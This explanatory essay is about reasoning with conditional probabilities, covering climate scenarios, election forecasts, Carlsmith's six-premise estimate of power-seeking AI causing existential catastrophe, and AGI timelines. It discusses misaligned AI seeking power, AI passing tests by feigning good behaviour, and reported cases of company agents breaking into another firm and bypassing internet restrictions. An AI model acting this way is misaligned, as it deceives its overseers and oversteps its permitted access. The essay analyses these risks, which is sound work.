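The IPCC adopted a partial solution in 2010, in a guidance note that Michael Mastrandrea, Christopher Field and colleagues wrote for its fifth assessment. The note gives report authors two scales. One rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The other assigns fixed probability ranges to ordinary words, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%.

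If one finding is conditional on another, the note advises authors to consider rating the cause and the effect separately, since the cause may be much less certain. The port city could report that a flood is about as likely as not if emissions are high, and that high emissions are unlikely. Readers can then see that the first rating isn't the overall chance of a flood. Reporting only the first rating would be just as accurate, but readers could misread it much more easily.

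The advice doesn't help when nobody will estimate how likely the scenario is. The IPCC partly did so for RCP8.5 in 2021, when an early chapter of its sixth assessment noted that researchers considered emissions that high unlikely, given recent developments in energy. But many of the results this applied to appeared far from that remark.

### The 2026 scenarios

ScenarioMIP, the group within CMIP that chooses emissions scenarios, published its plan for CMIP's seventh phase on 7 April 2026. That phase will inform the IPCC's next assessment. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Their reasons are the falling cost of renewable energy, the climate policies that governments have introduced and the path emissions have taken in recent years.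 Many of the lowest pathways in the old range also no longer fit what has happened since 2020, because the world didn't cut its emissions as they required.

The new set has seven scenarios. Research groups have not yet finished running them through full climate models, so the temperatures below come from a simpler model in Hausfather (2026), *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*.

| Scenario | What the world does | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
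|---|---|---|
| High | Rolls back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | Follows High until mid-century, then cuts carbon dioxide to net zero by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Keeps the policies of 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Delays stronger action, then reaches net zero around 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Acts fast enough to stay likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
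| Low-to-negative | Overshoots 1.5°C, then removes large amounts of carbon dioxide | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Limits the overshoot of 1.5°C as far as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

In the same simple model, the world warms by 4.7°C under SSP5-8.5. Carbon dioxide emissions between 2024 and 2100 are about half as large under the new High scenario.

Van Vuuren and colleagues are much more explicit about conditions than the papers that spread RCP8.5. They state that their High scenario is clearly not "business-as-usual" and that Medium should not be taken as the most likely scenario. They give no probabilities because, they say, researchers disagree on the methods and judgments needed to produce them. But they call a scenario plausible if it has a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", which is a rough statement about probability. They also expect people to consider the two extreme scenarios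 less likely than those in between.

They describe plausibility as "a subjective judgment" and add that it is also conditional. The scenarios deliberately leave out any harm that climate change does to society or ecosystems, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that harm and would otherwise count it twice. The group therefore judged the High scenario plausible for a world in which 3.3°C of warming does no damage. Whether a world that did suffer damage would or could keep emitting so much is a separate question, and it matters most for the hottest scenarios.

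### Did it become implausible, or was it always?

On 17 May 2026, President Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE" on Truth Social. He claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that "its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

The IPCC had made no such admission. ScenarioMIP's researchers wrote the paper, and they rejected the scenario's emissions but not the calculation of their effects. In the notation used for the dam, they lowered P(A) and left P(X|A) unchanged. If the world did burn that much coal, the projected warming would be as credible as before. But anyone who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was "business as usual" could easily conclude that scientists had withdrawn a forecast.

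Hausfather, Peters and fellow climate scientist Piers Forster responded that RCP8.5 was always a worst case, unlikely even if the world ignored climate change. Their response defends the people who made the scenario better than it defends those who used it.

In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke argues that the scenario was implausible from the start because its developers chose the forcing level first and then looked for social and economic assumptions that would reach it, and only implausible assumptions could. According to the American Enterprise Institute article *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, climate researchers should have changed course in 2017, when Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper came out.

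Choosing the forcing first doesn't make a scenario implausible, but it means that the scenario's inclusion in the set wasn't evidence that it was likely. Pielke's case for implausibility is better supported by the assumptions themselves, such as energy efficiency improving at half its historical rate. But van Vuuren said in 2019 that RCP8.5 had looked more plausible when his colleagues developed it, before solar and wind power became so cheap and countries adopted policies under the Paris Agreement. Hausfather wrote that continued growth in coal might have been a reasonable assumption in 2010. An outcome can also be unlikely without being implausible, and much of the argument fails to distinguish the two.

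Hausfather has tried to quantify the disagreement. Warming under SSP5-8.5 ends up about 1.7°C higher than under current policies. He attributes roughly 0.7°C of this gap to real progress in cutting emissions and the rest to a starting point that was never particularly likely. If that is about right, both sides are partly correct, but Pielke's side explains more of the gap.

The split matters when someone claims credit for the change. AEI's article quotes a diplomatic text that praises progress under the Paris Agreement from an "expected" rise of more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to one of 2.3–2.5°C. The text attributes the first figure to projections but still calls it "expected". If part of the first rise was never likely, the comparison gives the agreement too much credit, much as the comparison with 2.2 million American deaths gave the government too much credit for its response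 to COVID-19.

ScenarioMIP released the emissions data for the new scenarios on 1 September 2026, and the first results from full climate models should follow later in the year. The new set leaves out RCP8.5, but the temperatures that people associate with it are still possible. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, the modelers' own summary, notes that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario if the climate is more sensitive than the central estimate.

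The port city can keep its work usable after the next scenario revision by recording the chance of a flood at each level of warming as well as under each scenario. Under RCP8.5, the world would almost certainly have passed 3°C, and the engineers would have reported a 75% chance of a flood. Under the new High scenario, they report 60%. Both estimates use the same underlying figures, a 75% chance of a flood if warming exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance if it doesn't. These figures may need to be broken down further, because sea level depends on how long the warming lasts as well as how far it goes.

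## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate of AI risk

The climate modelers described scenarios and left others to judge how likely they were. A forecaster can estimate a scenario's probability by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, as the reactor engineers did. The engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, but someone forecasting politics or new technology has to judge most steps without such records. A forecast about the 2016 US presidential election became the standard example of how this method can go wrong, and critics later raised the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence.

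### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his reasoning. Trump would have to get through six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each one.

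0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The clearer mistake is the 50% given to each of the last two stages. Those probabilities were supposed to assume that Trump had already won four times, and a candidate who had done that was probably much stronger than Silver had believed.

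A hypothetical forecaster in August 2015 thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, with a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next.

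| Stage | Chance of passing, if he passed the earlier ones | Chance of passing every stage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% |

Her answer is 11%, seven times what she would get by multiplying six 50% estimates together. If Trump passed the first four stages, she would give him a 72% chance of passing the last two, close to the market odds. Yet in August she would have given him a 50% chance of passing any single stage. A forecaster who considers the stages one at a time can easily write down 50% six times without noticing that the later figures should assume he has passed the earlier stages.

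Silver admitted in May 2016 that he had made a big mistake and had not just been unlucky. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he wrote that his early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and also discussed a claim in Silver's essay that the starting figure should have been 10% to 12%, which would still have made Trump's nomination unlikely.

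### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, named the general error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. A person lists several stages that an outcome requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this method can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that happen.

He gives several reasons. People may multiply the wrong probabilities, as in the Trump example. Even if they know to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they estimate each probability, they change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. They also overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight, and he never had to get through the sixth stage as Silver had described it. Finally, people are reluctant to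 give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who won't go above 70% for any stage will end up below 3% after ten stages, and a skeptic who wants a low answer can always add another stage.

Yudkowsky concluded that the method was "doomed" and that nobody should use it. He cited as its worst use a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed everything that would have to go right and had found the chances too low to justify signing up.

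Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right. For instance, he gave little weight to the possibility that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to attempt it would very likely have cheap computers. He agreed that it is hard to imagine such a future well enough. He also admitted that an earlier version had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thought these were mistakes in filling in the steps, and that the method itself was sound.

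He is right about the mathematics. The chain rule is a theorem, so if a product is too low, then at least one factor is too low or the outcome can come about in another way. But two disputed examples can't show whether people who use the method do better than people who guess the total directly. Kaufman also offered evidence from businesses that estimate what share of potential customers will complete every step to a purchase. In his view, they do much better by multiplying estimates for the steps than by guessing the final rate. However, such businesses can usually measure how many people complete each step, so they are closer to the reactor engineers than to someone forecasting whether the dead will be revived.

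Failing to multiply is also a mistake. Six independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, will all succeed only 53% of the time, and many people would guess higher. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain this alleged mistake. Perhaps people are used to chains in which success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

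Adding probabilities can mislead in the same way as multiplying them, as TFD describes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If an event can happen by any of several mutually exclusive routes, its probability is the sum of theirs, so a small overestimate for each route becomes a large one in the total. Ten routes with a true probability of 2% each add up to 20%, but a forecaster who puts each at 5% will get 50%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum openly. More often, people say only that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

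### The six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, applied the method to AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where he worked. He examined the worry that people will build capable AI systems with faulty objectives, and that these systems will seek power because power helps with almost any objective. If people could not stop them, humanity might permanently lose control of its future.

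Carlsmith's argument is about systems he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world that accurately represents what gaining power over people would make possible. For this argument, Carlsmith called a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

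Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises are true. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true | Probability of catastrophe if all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 8% |
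| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

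Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. He described all the figures as subjective and unstable, and gave brief explanations for most of them. He based the 65% for the first premise on his own view of AI progress, informed by several investigations at Open Philanthropy, and encouraged readers who expected faster or slower progress to use their own number. He thought the second premise could fail if groups of narrow, specialized programs did most of the work, since these might not plan in the relevant sense.

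Carlsmith found the third premise the most difficult. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected testing to expose many faults before deployment. A system might pass the tests by pretending to be better than it was, but he was unsure how common that would be.

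Carlsmith gave 65% to his fourth premise, that AI systems that seek power will cause a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. That much damage sounds extreme when considered alone, but he reasoned that if the second and third premises are true, companies are probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. Yudkowsky thought people fail to do this kind of updating. Carlsmith didn't go higher mainly because he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond.

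On the fifth premise, he thought a disaster on that scale would be a very bad sign, but that the world might still react in time. He had thought least about the sixth, which could be false if the AI systems created a good future.

### Several figures from one set of beliefs

Carlsmith's figures can be quoted as a risk of 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% or 38%, depending on which premises are assumed, as the last column of the table shows. A reader who is sure that APS systems will exist by 2070 but otherwise agrees with him would put the risk at 8%. A reader who also accepts that the incentives are strong and that alignment is difficult would put it at 25%. Two people who quote 5% and 25% from the same report may therefore agree about everything, just as the 10%, 2% and 0.6% for the dam all came from one calculation.

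The 8% is an average over every way the first premise could come true, whether in the 2020s or in 2069. If it comes true early, there are more years before 2070 in which things could go wrong and less time to prepare, so the right figure for someone who knows the date could be well above or below 8%.

The 5% already includes the chance that the first premise is false, so readers should not multiply it again by the probability that advanced AI arrives. In that sense it is an unconditional estimate. But it covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, and Carlsmith stated that such estimates are lower bounds even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. Neither the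 estimate nor this adjustment covers catastrophes in which people use AI to do harm, or in which AI fails disastrously without seeking power.

Carlsmith's wording makes these limits easy to miss. His introduction gives 5% as the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. At the end of the calculation, he calls it the probability of "existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070" without mentioning the premises, although in the next sentence he suggests adding a percentage point or two. A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* noticed that he treated the two probabilities as roughly equal. The commenter objected that this made Carlsmith about 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed like a lot of confidence even with the extra point or two.

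### How firm the 5% was

Carlsmith's estimate fell to about 1% when he used low probabilities for all the premises and rose to about 40% when he used high ones. Neither result requires an extreme view of any premise, because six probabilities of about 46% multiply to about 1%, and six of about 86% multiply to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

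This range appears in a footnote, while the 5% is in the abstract. The Reactor Safety Study also gave its error range in small notes away from its main figures, but its team claimed to know the chance of a core melt to within a factor of five. Carlsmith, who claimed no such precision, wrote that readers should hold his numbers "very lightly" and that he gave them mostly because a phrase like "significant risk" would be harder to disagree with usefully.

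Carlsmith tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy by restating the argument in an appendix with three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones (35%), and that deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%).

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455

This also rounds to 5%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it is not conditional on strong incentives. He thought that without those incentives, a misaligned system was less likely to look worth deploying.

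The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises are true, the three are also true, so the shorter argument should give at least as high a probability as the longer one, but it gives 4.6% and the longer one gives 5.1%. The difference is trivial for numbers this rough. The more serious limitation is that Carlsmith had already settled on about 5% and tried to make the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence of what someone who had seen only the three premises would have answered. He admitted that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

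He also pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that a bias in one method doesn't prove that another is better. Someone who guesses the overall probability directly still has to consider whether AI will arrive and whether people could control it, but doesn't write that reasoning down.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, and the report still shows the original six figures. At least one of them must have changed, so a reader who takes the 8% or the 25% from the report today is using probabilities that Carlsmith has since revised.

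### Soares and Lifland on the decomposition

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the report's reviewers, thought the 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend toward an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the method.

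His own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed figures for all six premises, expecting a lower answer, and got 69%. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points even though he was watching for the effect. But 69% is still high, so using six premises doesn't force a low estimate, and most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from a disagreement about AI.

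Part of that disagreement is about the fifth premise. Soares thought that very few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so if the fourth premise held, the fifth almost certainly would too. He also doubted that people would learn from a smaller disaster, given how little he expected them to do about future pandemics after COVID-19. Carlsmith replied that the public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters, suggested otherwise. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point and said he was thinking of revising his 40% for the premise. If he had doubled it to 80% and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have been 10.3%.

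Soares also objected to how Carlsmith tested for bias. Carlsmith had restated the premises in positive terms, as reasons why humanity would be fine, and again found a 5% chance of catastrophe. In these versions any one premise is enough for survival, but catastrophe still needs every step to go wrong, so the model is still conjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model of a disaster as one in which every condition has to hold, so the disaster can't be more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

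Soares argued that a real test would treat survival as the outcome that requires several things to go right. He illustrated this with numbers that were not his own estimates. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers address it seriously and competently (60%). The chance of survival is then 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Each input looks moderate, as Carlsmith's did, but the resulting estimate of risk is much higher.

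The example illustrates his point about framing well, but it ignores other routes to survival, which is the fault Yudkowsky described. For example, humanity may not need 20 years if the technical problem is easy enough. If a forecaster writes out both chains and they give 5% and 77.5% for the same event, at least one of them is missing something, and the forecaster can look for it.

Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many independent parts. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate, for example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides, so a fact that links several steps should become a premise of its own. For the nomination, he suggested asking directly whether Trump was an effective campaigner, as the invented forecaster did with her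 strong and weak candidates. For AI, he thought the speed of progress and the general incompetence of governments and companies might be such facts. But he saw no reason why the difficulty of the technical problem should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thought the premises encouraged people to ask whether some particular system will escape control and disempower humanity, when safety requires reaching a state in which no company or government anywhere deploys a system that could do this. He compared it to a board game, in which good players plan for a position they can win from rather than just trying not to lose on the next turn. If such a state is hard to reach, the later premises may deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give. Carlsmith agreed that reaching it mattered, but thought that focusing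 more broadly on good outcomes would raise too many other questions, such as how people might misuse AI that works as intended.

Lifland also assigned his own probabilities to the six premises and got 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%, so he thought the premises missed between a seventh and a quarter of the risk. Few people who multiply probabilities this way publish a separate figure for the risk their premises leave out, though readers could use it to see how far the lower bound is from the author's full estimate.

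The number of steps had a larger effect in a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditional events and put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at 0.4%. Transformative AGI here means roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work as cheaply as people can. The ten events average about 58%, and Carlsmith's six premises average about 61%. The two papers are about different outcomes, so their totals needn't agree, but the four extra steps account for most of the difference between Carlsmith's 5% and this 0.4%. To reach 10%, the ten events would have had to average 79%. Whether 58% or 79% is closer to the truth depends on how strongly success at one step predicts success at the next, which can't be worked out from the total alone.

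### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put Carlsmith's premises to *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. The participants first answered alone, then saw and challenged each other's views online, and could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results as medians.

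| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But if those premises are true, his figures give a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs give 0.5%. Someone who compared only the totals might conclude that the superforecasters doubted AI would become powerful, when they thought it more likely than Carlsmith did.

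The two totals for the superforecasters differ by a factor of five because multiplying the median for each premise doesn't generally give the median total. Each median may come from a different person, so their product may not be close to anyone's estimate. An example with three invented forecasters and two premises shows this.

| Forecaster | First step | Second step, if the first happens | Both |
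|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Cara | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

All three have multiplied correctly, and their median overall answer is 4%, but the product of the medians for the two steps is only 1%. Ann and Ben each think a different step is the main obstacle. The product can also be higher than the median overall answer. If Cara said 50% for each step, the product of the medians would be 25%, and the median overall answer would still be 4%.

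The superforecasters may also have given overall probabilities that differed from the products of their own figures. The survey described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether they would have given a different probability by estimating the total directly. Anyone who thought the product was too low had a reason to report a higher total. This may explain some of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the medians alone.

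The superforecasters' figures would be incoherent if they came from one person. Multiplying the first five medians gives a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power, but the group's overall answer for the catastrophe, which requires that loss of power, was 1%. This need not mean that any forecaster made an error. The 1% is the better summary of what the group believed about the whole argument, because each forecaster had considered all of it before anyone took a median.

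They also answered four questions about AGI, broadly meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Three were about when AGI would arrive, and one was about its chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They gave a 40% chance that it would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The 6% is conditional on arrival by 2070. Multiplying it by 40% gives a rough unconditional figure for catastrophes that follow such an arrival.

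| Figure | What it covers | Deadline for the catastrophe | What it supposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Carlsmith's six premises, from the product of the medians | 2070 | Nothing further |
| 1% | Carlsmith's six premises, from the overall answers | 2070 | Nothing further |
| 2.4% | Out-of-control AGI, where AGI arrives by 2070 | 2200 | Nothing further |
| 6% | Out-of-control AGI | 2200 | AGI arrives by 2070 |

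The highest of these is 30 times the lowest, and a writer could call any of them the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI. A fair comparison of the 1% with the 6% puts both on a similar condition. Dividing the 1% by the 80% chance of APS systems gives about a 1.3% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if such systems become feasible. The 6% is still almost five times as high, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

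AGI also seems a more demanding condition than APS systems, since the group gave AGI a probability of 40% and APS systems 80%. An APS system has to outperform the best humans at only some important tasks. Carlsmith accepted that the two figures are compatible, but wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions this distant, where they have less of a record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He was particularly unwilling to defer on the sixth premise, because he considered it largely a question of ethics. But using his 95% for that premise instead of their 40% would make little difference to the total, raising the product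 of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

Still, he wrote that the results, together with other evidence such as markets not pricing in explosive economic growth from AI, had made him "somewhat more skeptical" of his own reasoning, though he didn't give a new estimate. His article compares the superforecasters' 1% with the 5% from his original report. A year before they finished, he had already raised that figure to more than 10%, so the comparison understates their disagreement.

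## Forecasts that assume artificial general intelligence arrives

The superforecasters' 6% risk of catastrophe applied only if AGI arrived by 2070. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are usually conditional too. Someone who thinks AGI may never arrive can name a likely year only by assuming that it will. Others assume that nobody will slow AI development down, or that science will continue without a major disruption. Each of these assumptions makes the published date earlier than the one the forecaster would give without it.

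### The panel's median year of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked the panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked in which year this would happen, if it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

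The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. If they do, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's text states the condition, but its heading announces "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader of the heading would think the experts gave AGI a 50% chance by that year. By the law of total probability, they gave it about

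0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.40.

The second term is zero because if the panel doesn't agree before 2100, it doesn't agree by 2050 either. This makes the conversion much easier than it was for the dam or the collider.

| By the end of | If most panelists agree before 2100 | With nothing further supposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

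The unconditional median is the year by which the last column reaches 50%. If F is the conditional curve in the middle column, that year satisfies

0.80 × F = 0.50, so F = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625.

The conditional curve has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those two points gives 2057 or 2058, and a curve that flattens over time would give a slightly earlier year. Dropping the condition therefore moves the median by about seven years.

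The size of the shift depends on how likely the expert thinks AGI is to arrive before 2100. With the same conditional curve, an expert who gave a two-in-three chance would have an unconditional median of 2065. One who gave 40% would have no median year before 2100, because she thinks the panel will probably not agree this century. She could still answer "2050" to the institute's second question, and a newspaper could quote her as expecting AGI by 2050.

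The last column implies a 40% chance that the panel has not agreed by 2065 and a 20% chance that it agrees between then and 2100. Someone who held these views and reached 2065 without AGI should therefore lower the 80% forecast for 2100 to 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%.

All these conversions treat the group's answers as one person's. The 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products, as the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises showed. The 40% would be exactly right if the experts who thought AGI most likely also gave the highest conditional chance by 2050, because the same expert would then be in the middle on both questions. That seems plausible as a tendency, but some experts may think AGI is nearly certain but far away. The institute could avoid the approximation by multiplying each expert's own two answers and publishing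 the median of the results.

The superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median year of 2047. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, so their unconditional median would again be some years later.

The event depends on the panel's opinion, so a system could meet the definition before most panelists agree that it does. Such questions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report on the panel after readers pointed out an error in its handling of a question that depended on panelists' later judgments.

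The conversion can't correct errors in the experts' forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. By 8 May, before the survey closed, one model had already been measured at 3.1 hours. If the panel is also underestimating progress toward AGI, both the conditional and the unconditional medians are too late.

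### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder, a milestone that comes before AGI. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, moved his by a similar amount.

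The assumptions behind these dates were unclear. The group's supplementary materials implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. The forecasters later admitted that they had not thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on their forecasts would describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

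Kokotajlo's simplest calculation assumes that AI companies keep training new models. He estimates that AI already doubles the speed of software engineers at the leading companies, and he puts the milestone at a 20-fold speedup. If the gain from AI is the speedup minus 1, it has to grow from 1 to 19. He expects the gain to double every five months, so this takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the companies stopped training new models for a year, the estimate would be up to a year too early, even if all three of his inputs were right.

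Companies do sometimes pause training or withhold a model, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

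The project's condition, read strictly, was therefore already false. This hardly affects the forecasts so far, since a pause of a few weeks barely moves a date that is uncertain by years. But longer delays are possible. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely delays of different lengths are.

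Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody slows development. Suppose a reader accepts this and gives a 50% chance to no serious slowdown, 30% to a moderate one and 20% to a long one. She thinks a moderate slowdown would lower the chance of reaching the milestone by that date to 45%, and a long one to 20%. Her unconditional estimate is

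0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.475.

Her inputs are invented, but they show that someone can agree completely with Halstead about the technology and still think the milestone will probably come after January 2030.

A delay can also affect one forecast but not another. OpenAI can use a model internally without releasing it, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra need not delay the Automated Coder. The institute's panel was asked about a commercially available system, so an AGI that a company built but did not release would not meet the definition.

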